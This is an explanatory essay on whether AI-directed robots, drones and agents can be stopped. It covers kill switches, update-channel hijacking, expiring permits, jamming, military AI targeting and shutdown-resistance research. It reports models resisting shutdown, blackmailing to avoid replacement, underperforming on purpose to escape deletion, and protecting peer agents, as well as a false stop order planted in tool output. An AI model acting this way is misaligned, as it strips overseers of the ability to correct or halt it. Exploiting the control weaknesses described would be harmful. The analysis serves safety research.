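An emergency stop also works only if someone can reach it. It was designed for accidents, in which the robot isn't trying to keep anyone away. If the delivery system had locked the warehouse doors, the authorities could cut the building's electricity instead. Fixed arms would stop at once. Humanoids would continue on their batteries, which last about two hours in Unitree's popular G1, and would stop the same day if they could not recharge. Cutting the power is therefore a good means of control, but only if the authorities find every charger. UBTECH, another Chinese manufacturer,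 showed a humanoid in 2025 that changes its own battery in about three minutes, so a stack of charged batteries or a field of solar panels would keep it going for longer.

Cutting the network separates the robot from its planner. Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra is far too large to run on board, so a robot that used it would probably need a small local model in case the connection failed. If it did, that model might make the robot sit down or carry on with the last instruction. Figure announced in 2025 that its Helix system ran both the planner and the controller on chips inside the robot, so losing the network would not stop that machine. Armed drones pose the same problem, and people would have less time to solve it.

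### Stopping every robot at once

Manufacturers can disable many more robots than a person pressing a stop button can, because the internet connection they use to send software updates can also be used to lock a machine. In 2022, Russian soldiers took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN reported that the dealer locked the machines remotely and that the people who took them to Chechnya could not start them.

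AgiBot and Unitree made about three-quarters of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews, so these two companies could in principle disable most new humanoids. Both are Chinese, so a foreign government would have to ask for their help or Beijing's. Gruetzemacher also warns that disabling robots stops an AI system only if the system depends on equipment the authorities can reach.

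Whoever controls the update channel can use it to stop ten thousand robots or to give them new instructions, and the robots accept both kinds of message because they appear to come from the manufacturer. In 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in several Unitree models that could let an outsider take control of a robot. One compromised robot could also compromise others nearby. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems. But robots that run the same software also share its flaws, and Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research.

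If the manufacturer used the same AI model to write and check its updates, a rogue system might not have to break into the update channel, because it would already be working on it. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each update, sending it to a few robots first, and keeping the stop command on separate equipment that can't change a robot's software.

Gruetzemacher's proposed cryptographic authorisation takes this separation further. In a simple version, a computer under human control would issue each robot a digitally signed permit that expired after 24 hours, and a chip on the robot's power circuit would check the signature. Without a fresh permit, the motors would lose power. Stopping the robots would not require a command, so jamming the network could not keep them running. Someone who stole the signing key could keep robots running but could not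 use it to give them orders, so the key is a less valuable target than the update channel.

The scheme has drawbacks. If the permit computer failed for a day, robots in hospitals and warehouses would stop. Shorter permits would stop a rogue fleet sooner but make accidental stoppages more likely. The 5 million industrial robots already in use would need new hardware or an exemption. The check would protect people only while they controlled the factories, because an AI system that built its own robots could leave out the chip.

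## Can drones under AI direction be recalled or brought down?

After cutting a warehouse robot's connection, the authorities can lock the doors and wait for its battery to run down, but a drone that loses its connection is already in the air and may be carrying explosives.

The simplest kind of drone is steered by radio by an operator who watches pictures from its onboard camera and can turn it back before it strikes. An enemy can stop this kind of drone by *jamming*, or broadcasting radio noise so that the drone can't pick out its operator's commands. Jamming doesn't stop a drone that flies and chooses targets with its own computer. But a recall order also has to reach the drone by radio, so jamming may prevent its owner from calling it back. Encryption prevents an enemy from forging a recall order, but the enemy can still drown out a real one.

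Designers can reduce the trade-off. An autonomous drone can be built to still receive a recall order, which would usually reach it over friendly territory but often not over a battlefield. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that unspool an optical fibre behind them, typically 10 to 20 kilometres long. The operator keeps full control and has no radio link to jam, but the drone can fly no further than its cable allows, and each drone needs a pilot.

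Armies have a strong reason to do without the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

### Where the person sits

A drone attack has four steps. Mission planning determines where the drones go and why, and navigation gets them there. Target selection picks out a particular vehicle, building or person. The strike is the decision to fire or to crash into the target. Software can take over any of these steps without taking over the others.

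| Arrangement | Navigation | Target selection | Strike | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person steers | Person | Person | Person | The drone crashes, lands or flies home |
| A person approves | Software | Software proposes, a person chooses | Only if a person agrees | The drone can't attack anything new |
| A person supervises | Software | Software | Unless a person objects | The attack goes ahead |
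| No person after launch | Software | Software | Software | Nothing changes |

People still plan the mission in all four arrangements, though increasingly with software's help. The important difference between approving and supervising is what happens when nobody acts. If the operator is asleep, overworked or cut off by jamming, a drone that needs approval won't attack, but a supervised drone can go ahead. An enemy with a jammer can therefore remove the human control that a supervised drone is supposed to have.

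The capability in the last row is not new. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, searches an area for enemy radars and dives into one without a person choosing which. It can recognise a radar by its transmissions. Telling a military lorry from a civilian one by camera is much harder, but cheap drones now carry software designed to do this.

### Ukraine, the United States and China

Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times and Air Force Times) that every Ukrainian drone company interviewed left the final decision to strike to a human operator. The companies were describing their own products, and their answer covers only the last of the four steps.

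In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones that it had smuggled in by lorry. The service said some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes. The same month, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself.

Swarms, in which drones share information and divide work among themselves, were still small. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit had used swarming software in combat more than 100 times, usually with three drones. People chose the target area, and the drones worked out which of them would strike and when. The software's developer had tested it with up to 25 drones.

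Demonstrations have been much larger. In 2021, one operator at a US Army base controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to Raytheon, whose engineers wrote the software. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. Nobody was trying to jam or shoot down these drones, so the tests are weak evidence of how a swarm of that size would perform in a war.

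The Pentagon, the US defence department, wants more drones and a simpler way to command them. Under its Drone Dominance programme, launched in December 2025, it planned to buy more than 300,000 cheap attack drones by early 2028. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered $100 million in prizes for "orchestrator" software that would turn a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for many drones at once.

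### One system directing a fleet

A drone that can act alone is different from a fleet that one system directs. In September 2024, a single computer flew 10,197 drones in a light show over Shenzhen, a Guinness World Record. The drones followed prepared paths and made no decisions about where to go. The Harpy, by contrast, makes a decision on board without central direction.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by a powerful AI, with an even more powerful AI coordinating them across the world. He was mainly worried that a government would use such a fleet to seize power or crush dissent. The fleet would be at least as dangerous if nobody directed the AI coordinating it.

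How people could stop a drone fleet depends on where its decisions are made. If the drones are simple and a planner in a data centre controls every movement, shutting down the planner or jamming its link stops all of them. If the drones can finish a mission alone, stopping the planner only prevents new orders. Drones already in the air would continue with their existing orders and could still coordinate with nearby drones.

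Like today's robots, drones can't carry a leading AI model on board, so their own software could carry out a last instruction but not plan a new campaign. Once people had stopped the AI model directing them, the drones would remain dangerous only as long as they could fly, unless another instance of the model took over or machines on the ground could recharge and rearm them. As smaller models improved, drones could do more of the planning on board. Armies are also funding onboard autonomy to make fleets hard to jam, which would make a rogue fleet hard to stop.

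### A thousand targets in a day

No country is known to have handed a whole fleet to one AI system, but the United States has used AI to plan strikes on a large scale. Its forces, fighting alongside Israel's, hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on February 28, 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

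The planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to hit each target and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions. Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven, where its tasks included summarising documents. The weapons included crewed aircraft and missiles, and people approved the strikes, but Maven's output covered many of the decisions a system would have to make to direct a fleet of drones.

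The number of targets doesn't show how careful this approval was, because that depends on how many reviewers there were and how much they did beforehand. People doubt the value of the approval because a single officer reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, but with 42 officers on duty at all times, each target could have a full hour. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that American commanders had compiled lists of fixed targets over decades, that military lawyers examined them, and that reviewers would have looked again in the last day or two before a strike.

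Steven Feldstein, a former US official, is more worried. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check what Maven gave them, and that a design flaw could have outsized effects because the machine combines so much of the intelligence. Even if the error rate stays constant, more wrong strikes get through as the number of targets rises. As an invented example, if one proposed target in 100 were wrong and reviewers caught nine out of ten mistakes, one wrong strike would get through in every 1,000 targets and 13 in 13,000. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Newer versions may do better.

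Commanders are unlikely to give up AI's speed because it is useful. The head of US Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts differ slightly.

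The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A fence had separated it from the base since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the target data that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave commanders still labelled it as military, The New York Times (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the preliminary findings of the Pentagon's inquiry. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises, the note went unseen, partly because the military's computer systems didn't communicate with one another.

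Almost everyone who has investigated the strike agrees that the intelligence was out of date, but they disagree about the part AI played. Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the human analysts. They thought AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. Later press reports, citing US officials, blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision.

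Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. The Pentagon's inquiry might settle the matter, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, more than four months after lawmakers demanded them (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

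The two explanations are compatible. People put a false label in a database, and a system that made recommendations from the database may have made the label look freshly checked. If so, another ten minutes with the same data would have helped the reviewer little. Approval works as a separate safeguard only when the approver has information that the machine didn't supply, such as a recent photograph or a phone call to someone who knows the town. The same is true of an AI system that people no longer control, because the system would control what the approver saw.

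US Central Command, which ran the campaign, responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes might well have caught the error at Minab, but they also mean that AI systems increasingly check other AI systems, while people are further from the evidence.

### Stopping a drone after launch

The most direct way to stop a drone is to send it a termination command. The operator of a Switchblade, a small American attack drone, can call off a strike seconds before impact. The command requires a working link and someone with the right codes. If a rogue system held the codes, a link that resists jamming would help the system rather than the people trying to stop it. Some weapons can't be recalled. The United States can't call back its long-range nuclear missiles or destroy them in flight, partly because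 an enemy who learned the abort code could disarm them.

What a drone is programmed to do when it loses its link matters almost as much. Most civilian drones land or fly home, so jamming would ground much of the imaginary delivery business's rented fleet. But an AI system with access to the drones' software could change that setting.

The expiring permits that Gruetzemacher proposed for robots could also limit how far a drone flies. If a drone flies at speed v and its permit lasts for a time T, the furthest it can get from the place where it last received a permit is

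d = v·T

A drone flying at 100 km/h with a 30-minute permit can travel 50 kilometres before the permit expires. If the drone renews its permit by radio, an enemy can ground it by jamming the renewals, a weakness that autonomy was meant to remove. If it carries a permit for the whole flight, neither jamming nor its owner can end the mission early. A short permit issued at launch is a reasonable compromise for small drones with nearby targets, but not for drones that must fly all night.

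Geographic limits stop a drone from entering forbidden areas. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, used to block flights near American airports and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 it replaced most of those blocks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. An AI system that controlled DJI's software updates could remove the remaining blocks. If a drone finds its position by satellite, an opponent can also transmit false signals that make it miscalculate where it is.

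Batteries and fuel always run out, but how long a drone can fly varies widely. A small quadcopter comes down within about half an hour. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at about 180 km/h with a range of up to 2,000 kilometres, so it can stay up for about 11 hours. The Airbus Zephyr, an unarmed solar-powered aircraft, flew for 64 days in 2022.

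Jamming and interception don't depend on the drone accepting a command. Jamming works against drones that rely on satellite navigation or contact with a planner, but not against one that steers by comparing the ground below with stored images. Defenders can shoot down any drone in range if they have enough ammunition. On the night of September 6–7, 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine. Ukraine's air force reported that it shot down or suppressed 747 of them, or 92%. At that rate, about 780 drones would get through in an attack by 10,000, and probably more if the defenders ran out of ammunition.

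High-powered microwaves might do better against swarms, because they damage a drone's electronics whether or not it has a radio link. The American company Epirus reported disabling 49 drones with one pulse at a demonstration in 2025. The weapon has a short range, so it can defend a base or a power station but not a country.

All these measures are easier to apply before take-off. Drones need charging or refuelling, and armed ones need new warheads. People still do most of this work, so an army that has lost control of its planning system could order its crews to stop loading. It might not be able to recall the drones already in flight, but the next wave would not take off. This safeguard weakens as armies automate launching and rearming.

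### The rules

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define what is appropriate or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

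Two of its provisions cover lost links and runaway missions. A drone designed to attack only targets that an operator has selected must not choose new ones if it loses contact. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for instructions. These requirements are sound, but they depend on the weapon's software working as designed, and neither requires that operators always be able to recall an autonomous weapon.

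No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, after more than ten years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to develop rules within two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement left open whether the rules would be binding. All 128 members of the underlying convention must consent to the result, so any member can block it.

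The United States is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo sets a target of October 1, 2027 for a first working version. The new command needs authorisation from Congress, which could make reliable recall a condition of approval. The memo's two signatories wrote that if no legislation came, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers. On this schedule, the command would begin work about a year before the Geneva negotiators have to finish their text.

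## Will an AI system let itself be switched off?

Recall codes, expiring permits and emergency stops all work better if the AI system doesn't interfere with them. Long before any system was capable of trying to interfere, theorists began asking whether one would. The results of later experiments on real models only partly match the theory.

### Why a goal gives a reason to keep running

An orchestrator told to make the delivery business grow has a reason to keep running, because stopping would interfere with that goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized it in 2012. Bostrom's thesis of *instrumental convergence* holds that a few intermediate aims, including survival, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals would tend to share those aims. Stuart Russell, a computer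 scientist at Berkeley, made the same point using the example of a robot sent for coffee, which can't fetch it if it is switched off.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved mathematically in 2021 that, under certain conditions, most goals give an agent reason to avoid being switched off. Switching off leaves the agent in one state for good, while staying on keeps many states within reach. In a much simplified case with ten possible end states, one of which is being off, being off would be the best outcome for only one in ten randomly chosen goals.

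All of this assumes an agent that plans consistently towards a fixed goal, which a language model may not be. Its goal usually comes from instructions that change with every conversation, and it may abandon a plan halfway through. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have several goals at once. If the orchestrator also gives weight to what people want, then ignoring a request to stop helps one goal and damages another, and Bostrom's thesis doesn't determine which goal prevails.

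Training also does not pick goals at random. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár reached a result like Turner's by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. Thorstad finds this implausible, because models apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes.

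These are good objections to treating resistance as inevitable, but they give less reason to predict that AI systems won't resist. Developers are deliberately training agents to pursue goals over longer periods, and the better an agent does this, the more it resembles the agent described in the argument.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, the robot's only goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

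Suppose the orchestrator is deciding whether to buy a rival courier firm. It estimates a 60% chance that the purchase is worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

| Choice | If the purchase is good (60%) | If it is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let an owner who never errs decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

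Letting the owner decide is worth three times as much as making the purchase without asking, because the owner blocks the purchase exactly when it would do harm. This gives the orchestrator a reason to keep the off switch working, even though it rates the purchase as probably a good idea.

Real owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision at a rate e, the value of deferring becomes

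0.6·10·(1 − e) − 0.4·10·e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. If the owner is wrong half the time, the orchestrator does better by bypassing the switch and relying on its own judgement.

The orchestrator's confidence matters as much as the owner's competence. If it were 95% sure that the purchase was good, acting would be worth 9 and deferring 9.5 − 10e, so it would defer only to an owner who erred less than 5% of the time. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting should defer when the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot that is too certain of what an irrational person wants has less incentive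 to let that person switch it off. An AI system that really did understand a business better than its owner would, like the car, have reason not to let the owner switch it off.

The model's biggest assumption is that the robot wants what the person wants. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the game gives such an agent a reason to care what its owner thinks of its methods. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a related point about switches that go off at random. If the person's decision is unrelated to whether the action is good, the robot learns nothing from it and has no reason to wait for it.

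### The shutdown problem

If an AI system can't be relied on to share people's aims, perhaps developers could make it accept shutdown anyway. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem of building a *corrigible* agent, which tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair a broken shutdown button, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. They tried to write a goal that would make an agent corrigible without changing its other behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's team managed was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown or to repair a broken shutdown button.

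Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, narrowed the problem in 2024 to three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proved that the second requirement conflicts with some ordinary assumptions about rational choice. The agent in the theorem can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. It will reliably choose to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

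The theorem has six assumptions. Most are standard, for example that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it chooses by looking ahead. The contested one is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog wants to eat it but drops it when told to, because the command changes what it prefers. A request to shut down could change an AI system's preferences in the same way. The request is also evidence that something has gone wrong, which should make an agent that cares about consequences less keen to continue.

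This reply works if the agent cares what people want. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley argues for a separate solution because nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will care, or how to check whether it does without a much better understanding of models' internals. Thorstad accepts that full alignment is hard, but thinks an agent that falls short of it is still very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The two are partly arguing about different levels of risk. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI threatens human existence, but a system could do a great deal of damage short of that.

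Thornley proposes to avoid the theorem's conclusion by building agents that have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would rather make £2 million than £1 million in a five-year run, but has no preference between making £1 million in a five-year run and £2 million in a ten-year run. It therefore gains nothing by making a longer run more likely. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have trained small agents this way to collect coins in simple grid worlds. The agents scored close to the maximum both for collecting coins in the time they had and for indifference to how long they ran.

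Thorstad objects that this indifference makes an agent less useful. In one grid, an agent has two moves but can gain three more by stepping on a button. A conventionally trained agent learns to take whichever route yields more coins, while Thornley's kind picks at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. A delivery agent like this might not renew the cloud contract it runs on, which would be a tolerable nuisance for the owner if a person could renew it instead. A more serious limitation is that the published results come from toy worlds, which are far simpler than a company run by a language model.

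An opposite proposal is to make being shut down the AI's goal. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defends this against an objection from Soares and colleagues that such a system would manipulate people into switching it off, perhaps by threatening to do damage until they did.

### Maths problems and a robot dog

The best-known evidence comes from Palisade Research, which also ran the replication experiment with a chain of copies. In 2025 it gave thirteen models easy maths problems to fetch and solve one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would run a script to switch it off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's account of the study, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

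Nobody had told the models in those runs to accept shutdown. When Palisade added an instruction to do so, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction explicitly covered cases where the model could not finish its work. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research put a language model in charge of a robot dog that had to patrol a room containing a red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to keep the robot running in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the real and simulated rates differ. Palisade reports that the simulated figure fell to 2 in 100 when the model was explicitly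 instructed to allow shutdown.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) thought ambiguous instructions were a more mundane explanation for the behaviour. They rebuilt the maths experiment and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. The model had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, and its reasoning showed uncertainty about which instruction took priority. The reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle.

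They then changed the instructions. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's because they counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply.

| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow it | 84% |
| Told that allowing it comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
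| Asked to shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. If the models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have brought it out.

Palisade replied that it had never claimed the models had a drive to survive. Its researchers also believe that the models resisted largely to finish the task. But they had found that no single wording reduced resistance to zero in every model, and they argued that with enough searching someone can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. An operator who finds such a prompt still learns little about how the model will behave in situations nobody has tried. Rajamanoharan and Nanda agree that their wording is not a general remedy, and they regard the original result as a sign of accident risk.

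The two groups hardly disagree about the cause. The remaining argument, which took up much of the discussion beneath the DeepMind post, is about how reassuring this is. One view is that an agent that resists only for the sake of its current task is manageable, because people can write the task and put "always allow shutdown" at the top. The other is that this is the same reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom described, and that each new instance could work out afresh that staying on helps with its task, without any lasting wish to survive. The second view is right about the mechanism, and the first is right that instructions have so far been a powerful remedy. An escaped system is difficult for both views because its operators may no longer be the ones writing its instructions.

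Unfinished tasks don't fully explain why AI models sometimes resist being shut down or replaced. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, most of the models blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement shared the company's aims. The setting was contrived, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

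### How 2026 models respond to an order to stop

A message telling an agent to stop in the middle of a job might be fake, a possibility that the maths experiments left out. *ShutdownMod* (2026), by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues including Thornley, inserted stop orders into recordings of agents at work. In the main experiment, the agent could ask for verification that the order carried its operator's digital signature. Seven models faced 63,000 such tests. They failed to stop in 0.8% of the tests based on fixing software bugs, 1.4% of those based on real developers' sessions with an AI assistant, and 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

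The next table gives the results from Terminal-Bench and from two smaller experiments in which the agents could not check whether an order to stop was genuine. In one experiment, it was. In the other, the researchers hid a false order in a file or query result that the agent read during its work, so the agent should have kept working.

| Model | Did not stop (could check) | Did not stop (could not check) | Stopped for a false order |
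|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures on stop orders, a model that readily stops for its operator tends to stop for anyone, and one that ignores impostors may also ignore its operator. With signatures, Fable 5 went from ignoring nearly a quarter of genuine orders to ignoring none.

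Confirming that the order was genuine did not make every model comply. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had received this confirmation. Some agents explained that the task came first or was nearly done. In one case, Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, but it decided to hurry up and finish. In most of the failures on the two benchmarks, the agent kept working without refusing the order, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

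*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates by testing a different situation. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, give up access to a system or hand its work to a successor. The agent learns from its own checks that the right decision will leave it worse off, often permanently deleted. In the most closely controlled scenarios, the person then says nothing more. Across 15 models, agents delayed, resisted or tried to reverse the right outcome in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the episodes where agents did this, the right outcome never happened.

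Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always obeyed a verifiable order in the *ShutdownMod* tests. A model that obeys when told to stop can evidently still be unreliable when asked to decide. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues also count an agent that protests and then complies, or one that hands the decision back to the person, which is sometimes sensible. But the difference is too large to be explained by definitions alone, and an AI system that runs a company would often make the decision itself.

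Several conditions changed the rates:

- Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode halved the share of episodes in which resistance blocked the outcome, from 24% to 12%.
- Giving up access or compute produced the most resistance, in 69% of episodes. Accepting shutdown came near the middle of the nine types of decision.
- When the agent had to carry out the step itself, 82% of resisting agents blocked it, mostly by agreeing and then not doing it. When the step would happen unless the agent interfered, fewer than half did.

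The last result favours Gruetzemacher's expiring permits over a stop command, since a permit runs out whether or not the AI system does anything.

The reason that resisting agents gave most often was what would happen to them (37% of cases), followed by the task (30%) and other people (19%). A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also objected to a cost cut that would remove an ordinary tool at least as often as to one that would remove the agents themselves. So some of the resistance is reluctance to destroy useful things. Other results are harder to explain that way. Agents gave deliberately wrong answers on a short test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.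 *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) also found models that recommended keeping the current system when they played that system, and replacing it when they played the newcomer. The bias was strongest when the newcomer was less than 2% better.

Lower figures come from settings closer to ordinary work. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports self-preservation or similar behaviour in 5.1% of 1,680 samples, and the rate rose most when the task could not succeed without such behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. In one of those scenarios, removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Elstner, who worked on a study of four realistic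 settings, reports almost no scheming unless the prompt encouraged it, and says that prompts from real products rarely did. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own research software, with real opportunities for sabotage. The models took none of those opportunities unprompted.

Together, the experiments suggest that a current model will usually stop if its operator gives a clear order that it can verify. They don't support the idea that models generally resist shutdown to preserve themselves. But models still fail to stop more often than would be acceptable for an industrial emergency stop, and the failure rate varies with wording in ways that nobody can yet predict.

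### Agents that protect other agents

In a company run by AI, the order to shut down one agent will often go to another agent. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models in this position. Each model had to grade another AI agent's work or manage files that included that agent's weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other agent's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to protect the other agent, and it was told only that the two had worked together before. All eight models sometimes acted to save the other agent, at rates of up to 99%, and did so more often when the earlier collaboration had gone well.

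Kahn (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that models also treated their own shutdown differently when another agent was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with another agent present and 1% of trials alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts had not stressed the importance of the task. DeepMind had attributed earlier results of this kind to such emphasis.

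An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the models. It found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios, but not always of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, perhaps because Google had changed the model in the meantime. The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade, and the models protected the human about as much. Loyalty to other AIs is therefore an unlikely explanation. The models may just be lenient towards any colleague in trouble, which would still be a problem for whoever ordered the shutdown.

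### When the system is many agents

The off-switch game has one robot, and most of the experiments tested one agent at a time. The imaginary delivery business has two hundred instances. If each ignores a stop order with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that all n of them stop is

(1 − r)^n

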